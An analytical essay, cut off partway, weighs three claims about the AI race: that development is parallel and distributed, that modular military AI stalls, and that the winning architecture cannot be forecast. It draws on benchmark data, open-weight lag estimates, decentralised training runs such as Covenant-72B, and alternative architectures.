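# Distributed and centralised AI development, and whether the winner of a race to advanced AI can be predicted

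## What do the three claims say, and what would count as winning?

The race to advanced AI is a competition among companies and governments to build the most capable artificial intelligence systems before their rivals do. Several of the companies aim at artificial general intelligence (AGI), which means, roughly, an AI system that can do most intellectual work about as well as people can. Whoever gets there first might gain a great deal of money, or military power, or (on the more dramatic accounts) control over everyone else. So people want to know who will win, and three claims often come up together when they argue about it:

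1. Many groups will build many kinds of AI in parallel.
2. Military AI systems may be too modular to grow past a certain stage. (A modular system consists of separately designed parts that interact only through fixed interfaces.)
3. Nobody can forecast which architecture, or basic design, will win.

The three claims are that there are many AI designs, that the military ones have a handicap, and that the winner can't be predicted. Evidence for any one of them does little to support the other two, even though the first two sound like reasons for the third when all three are stated together.

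### Basic terms

An AI model is a computer program whose behaviour comes mostly from a very large set of numbers called parameters. Developers set these by training the model. They feed data through it, measure how far its output is from what they wanted, adjust the parameters slightly to reduce the error, and repeat this an enormous number of times. An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters anyone may download and run.

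Compute is the amount of calculation used to train or run a model or, loosely, the chips that supply it. Compute is expensive, which limits who can compete. A frontier developer is an organisation whose best model is at or near the highest capability yet reached.

Architecture means what the parts of a system compute and how information passes between them. Most of today's leading language models are versions of the transformer, a neural network architecture from 2017 in which "attention" layers combine information from different parts of the input. Predicting which architecture will win is different from predicting which company will win, because two developers can use the same architecture and produce models of very different quality when their data, compute and training details differ.

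### How the claims come apart

Suppose thirty companies are building all kinds of AI, and one design improves so steadily with added compute that any informed observer could predict that it would win. Armed forces also adopt this design and connect it to their radars and databases, and the combined systems keep improving. In this case, the claim about parallel development is true and the other two are false.

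Suppose instead that one government project holds nearly all the chips and everyone knows which design it is scaling up, while defence ministries elsewhere make do with subsystems whose makers never meant them to connect. Then only the claim about modularity is true. Or suppose the single project works on one design at a time and drops each for something nobody predicted, while the military scales whatever emerges without trouble. Then only the claim about forecasting is true.

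The parallel-development claim also has two parts, "many groups" and "many kinds", and either can be true without the other. A dozen laboratories that all train transformers are many groups working on one kind of AI, while a single laboratory with a dozen experimental designs is one group working on many kinds.

The claims about modularity and forecasting are also in tension. The claim that modular military systems will stall is itself a forecast about architecture, since it rules out a whole class of designs as possible winners. Someone can hold both views only by reading the forecasting claim narrowly, to mean that nobody can name the winner even though it may be possible to name some losers.

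### Three meanings of "distributed"

People who discuss parallel development often call it "distributed", and they use that word for at least three different things.

In the sense that matters most for the race, AI development is distributed when many independent projects build advanced AI and none of them controls most of the resources. In centralised development, one project or very few control most of the resources. Both terms concern ownership and decisions.

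In decentralised training, one developer or one group of volunteers trains a single model on computers in many places, connected over ordinary networks. *Nine Ways to Bias Open-Source AGI Toward Friendliness* (Goertzel and Pitt, 2012) describes a similar idea for OpenCog, the open-source AGI project on which Goertzel and Pitt worked. OpenCog then ran mostly as one application, but they reported a lot of interest in spreading it over cloud services or volunteers' computers, much as SETI@home spread its processing over home computers. That plan was for running a system, not training one, but in both cases a thousand machines can still serve one project with one design.

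The remaining sense concerns where the ability sits. *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) describes a "patchwork AGI", in which general intelligence first appears in a network of AI agents (programs that pursue tasks with some independence) although no single agent has it. In the paper's example, one agent takes on a financial report and divides the work among three others. The second agent searches for news and company filings, the third extracts the figures, and the fourth writes and runs code to find the trends. The first agent then assembles the summary. None of the four could have produced the report alone. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) applies the same idea to agents that are already AGIs, which combine into something like a fully automated corporation whose abilities far exceed those of its members. *An Alternative Trajectory for Generative AI* (2026) suggests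 that a society of specialist systems could deliver many of the benefits people expect from AGI without any single all-knowing model, if the specialists cover enough domains and can settle their conflicts.

Tomašev and colleagues note that the agents in a patchwork may all be copies of one base model, in which case a single company could own them all. Ability would then be spread over thousands of cooperating systems while development stayed completely centralised. So the growing use of cooperating agents is not, by itself, evidence that many developers will be at the frontier.

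### The closest published versions

The closest match to the claim about parallel development is in Tomasik's *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Future Suffering*, an essay that dates largely from 2014. Tomasik considers the possibility that one country leads in AI and takes over the world, but finds it "perhaps more likely" that AI development is distributed, either in the open, as in academia, or among governments working in secret. He argues that AI advances have come in small steps, that useful intermediate products spread through the economy, and that a small team cannot hold all the specialist knowledge it would need to get far ahead in every area at once. He also finds it plausible that a single dominant power emerges in the long run, so his version of the claim is about how AI gets built, not whether one power eventually dominates.

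In the older literature on open-source AGI, Goertzel and Pitt discuss a related subject but make none of the three claims. They ask whether open or closed development is more likely to produce AI that is friendly to humans. They lean towards open, on grounds they call qualitative, because they distrust self-appointed elites and because public code gets more criticism. They concede that a malevolent group could use the public code to build something dangerous. In one passage they imagine a team building an "AGI Nanny", a system meant to hold back dangerous AI until people understand it better, and competing with another team that is hurrying towards a rapidly self-improving AGI. Each team works from its own copy of the same codebase. This is parallel development with many groups and, at least to begin with, one kind of AI.

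The modularity claim has looser parallels in published work. Hudson Institute's *Treat AI as Intelligence, Not Technology* rejects the expectation that military AI will match or surpass human intelligence given enough data and computing power. On its account, military AI offers commanders many distinct forms of intelligence, such as expert systems, planning systems and machine learning, each with its own strengths and weaknesses. This describes a modular military but doesn't argue that modularity caps growth. Lindsay (2023), in the *Texas National Security Review*, argues that armed forces have run into more coordination problems as they have come to depend more on information systems, while the promised revolution in military AI keeps receding. The obstacle there is the organisation, and an army could face it even if its software were not modular.

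Other writers reject the premise that modular systems stall. *How AGI could end up being many different specialized AI's*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, treats it as possible, even likely, that the first systems that look like AGI will be modular. It draws on ordinary software engineering, where nearly all large programs consist of separate functions that exchange selected inputs and outputs, because this makes them easier to read, reuse and divide among programmers. Tomašev and colleagues cite a similar 2019 argument by the engineer Eric Drexler that superintelligent abilities are more likely to come from many coordinated, task-bounded services than from one unified agent. If either is right, AI advances through modularity, and a modular design would not by itself make the military fall behind.

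Of the three claims, the forecasting claim has the strongest support in earlier work. *Don’t Bet the Future on Winning an AI Arms Race* argues that no actor can have high, justifiable confidence of winning. Research runs along several lines at once, some of it secret; new algorithms undercut predictions based on hardware; and as AI makes experiments cheaper, researchers will spend more effort exploring new architectures. The essay confidently expects that, in the long run, advanced AI will allow the rapid design and deployment of new systems at scale, but it considers the path unpredictable, including how, when, by whom and in what order the advances will be made. Muehlhauser made a similar distinction in a 2016 study of AI timelines for the Open Philanthropy Project, a grant-making organisation. Over long periods, it is probably easier to forecast what machines will be able to do than which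 technical solution will do it, because economic incentives are tied more strongly to the ability than to any particular solution.

A small survey shows what that uncertainty looked like from inside the field. Goertzel, Baum and Goertzel (2010), in *How Long Till Human-Level AI?*, report the answers of 21 people who attended a conference on AGI in March 2009. The questions covered formal neural networks, probability theory, uncertain logic, evolutionary learning, a large hand-coded store of knowledge and several other approaches. No specific approach won strong support from more than a few respondents, and the largest group favoured probability theory. Several respondents advised spreading modest sums over groups with different approaches instead of funding one crash programme, which is sensible advice for people who do not know where to look. (Twenty-one attendees of one specialist conference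 are of course not the whole field.)

The choice of architecture may also matter less than it seems. Tomasik quotes the economist Robin Hanson, who worked for nine years as an AI researcher and "never saw an architecture choice make a huge difference" relative to other reasonable choices. If Hanson is right, failing to predict the architecture does little harm to a forecast, because the outcome of the race depends on the details, the data and the hardware.

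### First at what?

A lead is how far the best developer is ahead of the next, measured in capability or in time. One measure can change without the other, because a three-month lead is a larger gap in capability when progress is fast than when it is slow.

A decisive strategic advantage is a superiority large enough for its holder to dominate all rivals if it chooses. It may choose not to. Tomasik points out that the United States had a monopoly on nuclear weapons for several years after 1945 and did not destroy the Soviet Union with them. A leader has a decisive economic advantage when economic feedback keeps widening its lead until rivals cannot catch up. Some writers expect AI to bring such advantages quickly. Situational Awareness' *The Free World Must Prevail* holds that superintelligence will give a decisive military advantage. Writers have long disputed whether an early lead turns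 into lasting dominance. Much of the dispute concerns recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems speed up the research that produces better AI systems.

A singleton is a world with one dominant decision-maker. In a multipolar outcome, several powers of comparable strength persist, whether they are three companies or a vast population of AIs. A race can have a clear winner and still end in a multipolar world if the others arrive a month later and little changes in that month. A singleton can also arise without a winner, since Tomasik allows that rival factions might form one through a stable agreement to cooperate. The two outcomes can be hard to distinguish. Goertzel and Pitt recommend a community of AGIs whose members could correct one that went astray, but they raise the objection that such a community might count as a single AGI with a community inside it.

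All this assumes that somebody can tell when the race is over, but there is no agreement on what would end it. Tomašev and colleagues define AGI as a system that can perform any task that humans can routinely perform, which is much stricter than "most intellectual work". *An Alternative Trajectory for Generative AI*, from March 2026, reports little agreement on a precise definition but a consensus that nobody had yet built AGI. Researchers have long tried to settle the matter with tests. Goertzel and Pitt describe a workshop at which a dozen AGI experts tried to devise some and reached no definitive conclusion.

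The order of the milestones is disputed. Goertzel and colleagues asked their respondents about four: passing for human in conversation (the Turing test), solving problems as well as a third-grade schoolchild, doing Nobel-quality science, and surpassing human intelligence. Everyone put superhuman intelligence last or level with the others, but they disagreed about the rest. One respondent thought Nobel-quality science was easier than the Turing test, reasoning that a machine would have to hide its superiority to pass for human. If the milestones can arrive in different orders, a different developer could reach each one first, and each could claim to have won.

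Something like this already happens on a small scale. Liao, Li and colleagues (2026) observe in *Position* that no single model dominates every benchmark, or standard test. The contest between states adds another way to define winning. *DoD & AGI Preparedness* describes two AI races under way, one of which is competition with China for economic and military supremacy. A winner would be even harder to identify with a patchwork AGI, which Tomašev and colleagues warn may have no clear moment of arrival. They propose watching for networks of agents that routinely solve problems no member could solve alone, across a wide enough range of domains. If agents from twenty companies made up such a network, it would be hard to say which company came first.

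A forecast about the race therefore has to name what it predicts, by what measure and by what date. There are four main candidates.

| What the forecast names | What would confirm it | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| The winning architecture | The most capable systems on the stated date use the named design | They use a different design, or several designs share the top |
| The leading developer | The named organisation is ahead on the stated measure and date | Another organisation is ahead |
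| The number of serious contenders | The count of developers within a stated distance of the best matches the forecast | The count falls outside the stated range |
| Lasting dominance | The leader holds off determined rivals for the whole stated period | A rival catches up, or overtakes |

The number of contenders depends almost entirely on how far behind the frontier a project can be and still count. A survey by the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute (2020) found 72 active AGI research projects in 2020, but an active project is not necessarily a serious contender, and far fewer organisations have ever been near the frontier at one time. One successful challenger would refute a claim of dominance, while ten years without one would only make it more believable. Whether a forecast about architecture counts as correct depends heavily on how specific it has to be. A respondent in 2009 who picked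 neural networks would have been right about the broad family but would not have predicted the transformer, which did not yet exist. Most of the respondents agreed that combining many approaches would beat any single one, and a supporter of that view could cite today's transformers, with search engines and code tools attached, as confirmation.

The claim that nobody can forecast the winning architecture is harder to test than any row of the table, because it is about what forecasters can do. One correct guess does not refute it, since if enough people guess, someone will be right. Refuting it would take a series of forecasts that were made in advance, were specific enough to be proved wrong, and did better than simply predicting that the next winner will look like the current one.

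## Are many kinds of AI being developed in parallel?

Many organisations are building advanced AI if one counts projects that trail the leaders by some months, but only a handful are close to the frontier. As far as outsiders can tell, these few are all building the same kind of system. Other kinds of AI are being developed, but mostly as speculative research that has yet to produce a leading model.

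### How many contenders are there?

By the strictest count, three companies were at the frontier of AI development in late 2026, all of them American. *The State of AI Report 2026* (Benaich, 2026) describes the frontier as "a three-lab race" between Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. This is one investor's judgement, but the release dates are consistent with it. TecAdmin (2026), a technical website that compiled the vendors' announcements, lists new flagship models from all three companies between 9 and 18 November. The Chinese technology group Alibaba launched Qwen4-Max in the same ten days.

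The number of companies with competitive models grows quickly as the standard for "competitive" loosens. Epoch AI, an AI research organisation, combines many benchmarks into a single score called the Epoch Capabilities Index. In its data to May 2026, the best model scored about 159. At least four American companies (OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta) had a model within five points of that. At least three Chinese companies (Moonshot, Alibaba and Z.ai) were within ten points, and xAI from the United States and DeepSeek from China were within fifteen. The scores are rough (the top model's uncertainty range was about 156 to 167), so a five-point gap may not mean much.

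There are three, seven or nine serious contenders, depending on how strictly they are counted, and all nine are American or Chinese. Even the highest count is far below the 72 active AGI projects that the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute found in 2020.

### Who has the computers?

AI compute looks widely spread when counted by building. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) estimated the world's AI compute as equivalent to 15.7 million H100s, an Nvidia chip used as a common unit. One of the largest data centres, which Amazon built for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana, had the equivalent of about 300,000, or less than 2% of the total.

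But a single company can train a model across many data centres. Microsoft, Google and other large companies are linking gigawatt-scale data centres so that several can work on one model. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* describes a single 10-gigawatt training run across a dozen sites, thousands of kilometres apart, although it expects developers to build bigger individual sites first. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) distinguishes runs like this, in which a large cloud company uses its own clusters, from training by communities over the internet. Only community training could add new contenders.

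The supply of chips is more concentrated than the supply of data centre buildings. Epoch AI's total covers chips from Nvidia, Google and Amazon, which all depend on TSMC in Taiwan to manufacture their most advanced designs. Google and Amazon also rent out cloud capacity, so a new AI company may rent its computers from a rival.

Epoch AI's estimates of the computation behind individual models suggest that this concentration protects the leaders less than one might expect. xAI's Grok 4, from July 2025, took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP (basic arithmetic operations), an estimate that Epoch AI labels speculative. Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, from January 2026, took about 5.8 × 10²⁴, or roughly one eighty-sixth as much. Yet Kimi scored 148.2 on the capabilities index and Grok 4 scored 147.4, which is a tie given the uncertainty. More compute gives developers a lead, but followers seem to be able to make up much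 of the difference with better methods and some time, which was about six months in this case.

### How far behind are the open models?

Kimi K2.5 is an open-weight model. Such models affect the number of contenders because they give every would-be developer a starting point. Researchers have studied extensively how far they trail the leading models.

The usual way to measure how far open models lag behind closed ones is to take a new open model, find the earliest closed model that was equally good, and count the months between the two releases. Epoch AI used this method in May 2026 and found that the best open models had lagged by an average of four months since January, or 8 points on its index, which is about the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page lists its October 2025 estimate as about three months. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026)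 used a different index and found that Z.ai's GLM-5.2 had matched a closed model released 3.4 months earlier.

*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a July 2026 paper from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), looks only at hacking skills. It estimates that open models lag the best closed models by 4 to 7 months, compared with 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. The range comes from two kinds of test. On 70 short tasks, each exercising a specific skill, the open model GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models from four months earlier. AISI also ran it in simulated company networks, where a model has to carry out a whole attack on its own. In one 32-step attack, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours, GLM-5.2 got only as far as a model almost seven months older. AISI gives the simulated networks less weight because it has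 fewer of them, and it notes that it made no special effort to get the best out of the open models.

Several things suggest that the true gap is at the wider end. In April 2026 two closed models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had seen, and AISI warns that its result does not predict whether open models will repeat them. In October, Epoch AI put the lag on hacking at 6 to 7 months for the newer GLM-5.3. CAISI, the American government's counterpart to AISI, judged GLM-5.2 probably the best open-weight model at hacking when it came out, but still significantly less capable than the strongest closed American ones. And *How far behind are open models*, a post on the forum LessWrong, compares public benchmarks with private ones and concludes that the public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two. (The same post concedes a possible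 error the other way. People who run private tests on Chinese models often rent them from outside providers, which may serve degraded versions.)

The method measures how long ago the frontier was where open models are now, which isn't the same as how long they will need to reach today's frontier. If the closed labs have just sped up, catching up will take longer than the measured lag.

Even so, a model six months behind the leaders can do useful work. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) consider GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3 capable of many of the coding and agent tasks that made Anthropic so much money. AISI also found open models much cheaper to run. One long attempt at a simulated network cost about $85 with Anthropic's closed Opus models, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, although DeepSeek's model didn't get as far.

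The open-weight models in these comparisons come from Chinese companies that train them conventionally, each with its own cluster and staff. Releasing the weights brings more users and imitators, but it adds contenders only if people without a data centre can train comparable models, which some are trying to do.

### How decentralised training works

In ordinary training, thousands of chips work on one model together. Each chip processes some text and calculates a small improvement to the parameters, then all the chips combine their results before continuing. *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet*, an article on the news site Transformer, explains that the chips exchange updates several times a second. Fast cables make this possible inside a data centre, but home internet connections, which upload at around 60 megabits a second, are far too slow. Epoch AI calculates that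 training a model the size of DeepSeek-V3, with 671 billion parameters, would take about 5,000 years over such connections.

The remedy is to exchange less, and less often. Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026), in *Covenant-72B*, describe the largest run of this kind, which works in rounds:

1. Every participant starts with an identical copy of the model and trains it alone on a separate share of the text. In Covenant-72B this took 30 training steps, or about 20 minutes.
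2. Each participant subtracts the new parameters from the old ones to get the net change.
3. Each participant compresses the change. The software splits it into blocks of 4,096 numbers, keeps the 64 largest in each block, and rounds those to 2 bits apiece.
4. Each participant saves whatever the compression threw away and adds most of it to the next round's change, so that small but persistent adjustments get through eventually.
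5. Everyone downloads the compressed changes, averages them, and applies the average. All the copies are now identical again.

In symbols, if $\theta$ is the shared set of parameters, $\Delta_r$ is participant $r$'s change, $e_r$ is what that participant has saved from earlier rounds, and $C$ is the compression, then with $R$ participants

$$\hat\Delta_r = C(\Delta_r + 0.95\,e_r), \qquad \theta_{\text{new}} = \theta - \frac{\alpha}{R}\sum_{r=1}^{R}\hat\Delta_r$$

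where $\alpha$ sets how far to move. It was 1 for most of the run.

Compression reduces the data in each exchange by a factor of about 146. A block of 4,096 32-bit numbers takes 131,072 bits. After compression it holds 64 numbers, each using 2 bits for its value and 12 bits for its position in the block, which comes to 896 bits. Exchanging data once every 30 steps, instead of at every step, reduces communication further. Communication took about 70 seconds per round, so the chips spent roughly 94.5% of the time computing.

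Another problem was that anyone with the right hardware could join and the network rewarded contributors, so someone might submit rubbish or copy a neighbour's work. Software called a validator therefore tested a sample of the submissions to see whether they improved the model. It also checked whether each one improved the model more on the participant's assigned text than on other text, which a copied submission would not do. It scaled every submission against the typical size so that no single participant could dominate the average.

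The result was Covenant-72B, a working model with 72 billion parameters, trained on about 1.1 trillion tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). It scored 67.1 on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, against 65.6 for Llama 2 70B, which Meta trained in a data centre on nearly twice as much text. But Llama 2 dates from 2023, and Clark (2026), in *ImportAI 449*, calls Covenant-72B basically a standard language model that people would have been pleased with in 2023 or 2024.

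Each participant in the run also needed at least eight of Nvidia's B200 chips, which are expensive data-centre hardware, and on average about 17 participants contributed to each round. *Agora* (2026), a report from the company Pluralis Research, describes a run closer to the popular image of training on ordinary computers. It used 330 contributors' machines, mostly with consumer graphics chips, over 40 days. The system divided the model among the machines, so none had to hold all of it. It achieved 63% of the efficiency of a centralised cluster, but the model had only 8.6 billion parameters.

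These runs can be compared with the big ones by training compute, which is roughly six operations per parameter per token. The figures below for Covenant-72B and Pluralis-8B use that rule of thumb, and the rest are Epoch AI's estimates.

| Model | Who supplied the computers | Training compute (FLOP) | Compared with Covenant-72B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pluralis-8B (July 2026) | 330 contributors' machines | 2.6 × 10²² | about 1/18 |
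| INTELLECT-1 (2024) | Up to 14 approved machines, 8 chips each | 6 × 10²² | about 1/8 |
| Covenant-72B (March 2026) | About 17 participants at a time | 4.8 × 10²³ | 1 |
| Kimi K2.5 (January 2026) | One company | 5.8 × 10²⁴ | 12 times |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | One company | 6.6 × 10²⁵ (speculative) | 140 times |
| Grok 4 (July 2025) | One company | 5 × 10²⁶ (speculative) | 1,000 times |

The gap to the frontier models of late 2026 is probably even larger, because frontier training compute had recently been growing about fivefold a year.

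Epoch AI found that decentralised training runs had grown about twentyfold a year since 2020. If they and frontier runs kept growing at the same rates, decentralised runs would catch up in about five and a half years. Epoch AI considers frontier-scale training over the internet technically feasible but doubts that anyone will gather enough machines this decade. Folding@home, the largest volunteer project of its kind, simulated proteins, and at its peak it could have trained something like GPT-4 in 100 days. The Bitcoin network represents about $30 billion of equipment, which is enough investment for a frontier run, but its owners are paid to run it and its chips cannot train AI.

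Adding participants also lowers performance, because copies of the model that train separately diverge. With the basic version of the method, going from one participant to eight lowers performance about as much as losing a third of the compute. Epoch AI roughly extrapolates that 10,000 participants would need six times the compute of a centralised run to do equally well.

Recent growth seems to have been slower than the long-run trend. The previous record was Consilience 40B, a 2025 run by the company Nous Research, and the rule of thumb gives Covenant-72B only about 1.6 times its compute. Two runs are weak evidence of a slowdown, but Nous then changed course, announcing in *The Next Phase of Psyche* that it would train several new models in parallel and move "from provability to performance". Others still plan to train larger models. BlockEden.xyz's *Bittensor's SN3 Bets the Network on a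 Trillion-Parameter Training Run* (2026) reported in April that the network behind Covenant-72B planned a model about fourteen times larger.

If distributed training succeeded, it would add a contender that gets its chips in an unusual way, but the AI it builds might still have a common design. For example, at least 70 participants contributed to Covenant-72B over the whole run, and they all trained the same transformer, in the style of Meta's Llama 3.

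### What the leading models have in common

The leading companies publish little about the internal design of their best models, so the evidence that these models are alike is partly indirect. Judging by TecAdmin's list, the flagship models of November 2026 look very similar from the outside. Those from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and Alibaba can all take in about a million tokens at once. The three American companies' models also reason at length before they answer, and users can usually choose how much.

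Alibaba discloses a bit more. Qwen4-Max is a "mixture of experts", a transformer in which some layers are replaced by many alternative sub-networks. A small router picks a few of them for each token, so the model can hold a lot of knowledge without using all of it at every step. Qwen4-Max has 2.4 trillion parameters and uses 71 billion at a time, or about 3%. An older Alibaba model in Epoch AI's data, Qwen3-235B-A22B, is also a mixture of experts, and its name gives its 235 billion total parameters and 22 billion active ones.

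The training is also similar. Developers first train a model to predict the next token in a vast amount of text. Then they have it attempt problems, typically ones whose answers a computer can check. In one common method, the model attempts each problem many times, software scores each attempt relative to the others, and training makes the steps in the better attempts more likely. Epoch AI says this kind of training became prominent only around 2024, yet by late 2026 all the leading companies were selling models that reason in this way.

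Similar products could still be built on different designs, and a laboratory with a better architecture would have good reason to keep it secret. The companies' public research and the open-weight models show no sign of a wholly different design at the frontier, but outsiders can't rule one out.

### The live alternatives

Researchers do have other ideas, and four come up most often. They differ from the standard recipe at different levels.

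The smallest departure from the transformer replaces only some of its attention layers. In an attention layer, the model compares each token with all the earlier ones, so doubling the length of a text roughly quadruples the computation. A state-space layer reads the text in order and keeps a running summary of fixed size, so doubling the length only doubles the computation. The summary loses details, so developers usually combine the two kinds of layer. The Israeli company AI21 Labs released such a hybrid, Jamba, in 2024, with one attention layer for every seven state-space layers. Nvidia followed in 2025 with its Nemotron-H models and reported accuracy on a par with similar-sized transformers at up to three times the speed. Alibaba's Qwen3-Next, also from 2025, replaced attention in three quarters of its layers with a related mechanism that needs less computation. So at least one serious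 contender is backing this approach. Hybrids could become standard without most users noticing, and people would disagree about whether they counted as a new architecture.

A standard language model produces one token after another, whereas a text diffusion model starts with a blank or scrambled passage and fills it in over several passes, working on many tokens at once. Google DeepMind demonstrated an experimental version, Gemini Diffusion, in May 2025, and a start-up called Inception Labs sells a family of diffusion models named Mercury. Both companies advertise speeds of more than a thousand tokens a second. A group of researchers in China trained an 8-billion-parameter diffusion model, LLaDA, that was competitive with Meta's Llama 3 model of the same size. That result is respectable but a long way from the frontier, and the network inside LLaDA is still a transformer.

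Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks who was for years Meta's chief AI scientist, wants to change what AI systems learn to predict. He argues that predicting words will never give a machine a proper understanding of the physical world. His alternative learns from video by predicting an abstract description of a hidden part of a scene, ignoring unpredictable details such as the exact position of every leaf on a tree. He hopes a machine with such a "world model" could plan by imagining what its actions would lead to. Meta's V-JEPA 2, a 2025 model that also uses transformers, learned from over a million hours of video and then from about 62 hours of robot recordings. Robot arms could then use it to pick up and move objects in laboratories that had supplied none of the training data. LeCun left Meta at the end of 2025 and founded a company, Advanced Machine Intelligence, to pursue the approach.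 It has produced results in robotics that chatbots have not, but it has not yet demonstrated general reasoning.

LeCun's group isn't alone in working on robots. Benaich reports that S1, a model from the company Skild, carried out unfamiliar tasks after seeing a video demonstration. It scored 66% on the company's own measure, against 9% for a version that was instructed in words. Benaich invests in robotics and world-model companies, though he does not list Skild among them. If machines that act in the physical world need different designs from machines that write, robotics seems the most likely field for a second kind of AI to develop alongside the first.

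Hyperon is the most radical of the four. It continues the work that produced OpenCog, the open-source project from Goertzel and Pitt's 2012 paper. Goertzel's *Avoiding AGI Catastrophe, Part 1* describes a system in which neural networks, logical reasoning under uncertainty, and evolutionary learning (which breeds and selects programs) all work on one shared store of knowledge. The system can also rewrite parts of that store. Its logic doesn't require all its knowledge to be consistent, and it assembles a consistent picture of some part of the world when needed.

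Hyperon would also let developers without giant data centres compete to build advanced AI. Standard training uses backpropagation, which sends error signals back through the whole network, so all the chips have to coordinate closely. Goertzel prefers methods such as predictive coding, in which each part of a network learns mostly from its neighbours. Large numbers of ordinary computers could then do the training. SingularityNET, a group of projects that Goertzel leads, is building a network for this with no central owner.

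The evidence for all this is thin. Goertzel writes that his team is "not far from" systems that beat the big companies' language models in key practical ways, and that its agents are remarkably good at improving their own code, but he gives no test results for either claim. He has worked towards his approach for decades, and he concedes that it is in many ways less mature than the companies' approach, although it is older. This doesn't show he is wrong, since neural networks also spent decades out of favour, but Hyperon is currently a research programme rather than a contender.

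Researchers are developing many different ideas for AI, but the money and the best results are concentrated in one kind, to which hybrids are closely related.

### Why separate projects build the same thing

One might expect rivals to try different things, if only to avoid finishing second with the same design. Several pressures push the other way.

AI developers borrow methods from one another. Covenant AI built Covenant-72B using an architecture from Meta, Google's software for splitting text into tokens, and a collection of web text that other researchers had published. Even its way of training with little communication grew out of work at Google DeepMind. A newcomer that borrows all this can start near the frontier, while one that invents a new architecture also has to rebuild the tools that go with it. People also carry methods between companies, and Anthropic's founders, for example,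 came from OpenAI.

Hardware narrows the choice of designs further. The chips everyone buys are very good at multiplying large grids of numbers, which is most of what a transformer does. A design that needs some other kind of calculation will seem slow on them, even if it would run well on a chip built for it.

New architectures are also risky. One that does well in a small experiment can disappoint at a thousand times the size, and the only sure way to find out is to pay for the large run. Even familiar designs need adjustments during training. Lidin and colleagues had to change their training schedule partway through because they had fewer participants than planned, and again when progress levelled off late in the run. Because they were using a standard transformer, they could draw on years of other people's experience. A company about to commit a large part of its chips for months has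 strong reason to choose the design whose problems it already knows.

The most obvious reason for projects to diverge would be a stall in progress. While adding compute and data to the standard recipe keeps working, projects that try something else fall behind, but if returns dried up, other approaches would be the only options left. Cheaper experiments would also encourage divergence. Benaich describes "autoresearch", a program by the researcher Andrej Karpathy in which an AI agent edits a model's training code, runs five-minute experiments on a single chip, and keeps the changes that work. A laboratory that can try thousands of variations overnight has room to include unusual ones. It would still have to pay for the final large run, though, and agents that have learned from existing research might just get better at refining transformers.

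Different circumstances can also lead developers to different designs. Developers who train over slow connections want a model that needs little communication between its parts. Pluralis restructured the signals that pass between layers to shrink them up to a hundredfold, and other groups have placed the "experts" in a mixture-of-experts model on different machines. These models are still transformers, but a constraint that the big companies don't share has begun to shape them. Secrecy could have a similar effect, since laboratories would have less of each other's work to copy if they stopped publishing.

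### Will AGI come from an ecosystem?

Another argument for parallel development does not depend on there being many leading developers or many designs. In a May 2025 LessWrong post, *AGI will result from an ecosystem not a single firm*, Low (2025) objects to stories in which a single company builds AGI and its executives end up with enormous power. He mainly criticises *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario in which the leading company uses AI to speed up its own research and increases its lead over everyone else.

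Low argues that an AI company depends on investors to pay for its growth, cloud companies to supply computers, and chip-makers to supply the cloud companies. When OpenAI tried to build more of its own data centres and rely less on Microsoft, it took on SoftBank as a large new investor and Oracle as a new supplier. All these partners can see some of what the company is doing and press it to change course. Low's example is OpenAI's boardroom crisis of 2023, when the board removed the chief executive, Sam Altman, and soon took him back. The board turned out to be weak, but Low thinks Altman could not have prevailed without Microsoft.

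Low also questions the revenue forecast that *AI 2027* relies on, in which OpenAI could reach $100 billion a year by mid-2027, partly by renting out AI workers for between $2,000 and $20,000 a month. He doubts that OpenAI could charge so much with rivals less than a year behind. He adds that every answer uses compute, whereas Netflix can add subscribers without making more films. To earn large revenues, OpenAI would need many other firms to integrate its models into the way real organisations work. Serving all those customers would use chips that might otherwise go to research, which would slow the feedback loop that the scenario depends on.

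His prediction about prices seems to have held up. TecAdmin's figures show that in November 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI each charged 20% less for their new flagships than for earlier ones. Both charged $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, while Alibaba charged $1.50 and $4.50. These prices reflect competition. The dependence on partners is just as visible, since Anthropic sells its newest model through Amazon, Microsoft and Google, and Google is one of its two closest rivals.

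Low's doubts about revenue have held up less well. Cloutier and colleagues put Anthropic's annual recurring revenue above $65 billion in August 2026. The forecast was about a different company, but this figure suggests that an AI laboratory can approach $100 billion in revenue roughly on the schedule Low questioned, even with falling prices. If money is limiting the leading laboratories, it is limiting them less than he expected.

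The larger problem with Low's argument is that dependence on partners doesn't make development distributed. A cloud company that supplies the chips, or a consultancy that installs the product, doesn't choose the architecture or train the model. Partners may have a say over money and timing, but they won't necessarily use it to slow development. An investor who has put in billions may well want the company to hurry. If Low is right, partners limit how freely the winner can act, but this does little to show that there will be many winners or many kinds of AI.

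One reader of the post objected that ChatGPT had needed only a well-funded start-up with good researchers, not an ecosystem. That understates Microsoft's part, since OpenAI was already training on Microsoft's computers. But the same reader suspected that superintelligence would come from swarms of existing AI systems doing research, not from larger data centres. If so, investors and suppliers would matter less, because the company could make its decisive advances with hardware it already had. Low concedes that his economic constraints apply less and less once somebody has built superintelligence.

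Low's argument also fits some companies better than others. OpenAI and Anthropic rely heavily on partners, whereas Google designs its own chips, runs its own cloud and already has billions of users. Low answers that Google has shareholders and a public listing. These do constrain Google, but less than depending on a rival for computing power would.

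## Does building a system from separate parts limit how far it can grow?

The claim that military AI is too modular to keep growing rests on the general engineering idea that a system of separately designed parts eventually stops improving, while a unified system keeps improving. But in the classic theory of the subject, most complex systems exist only because somebody, or evolution, could assemble them from parts.

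### Why parts help

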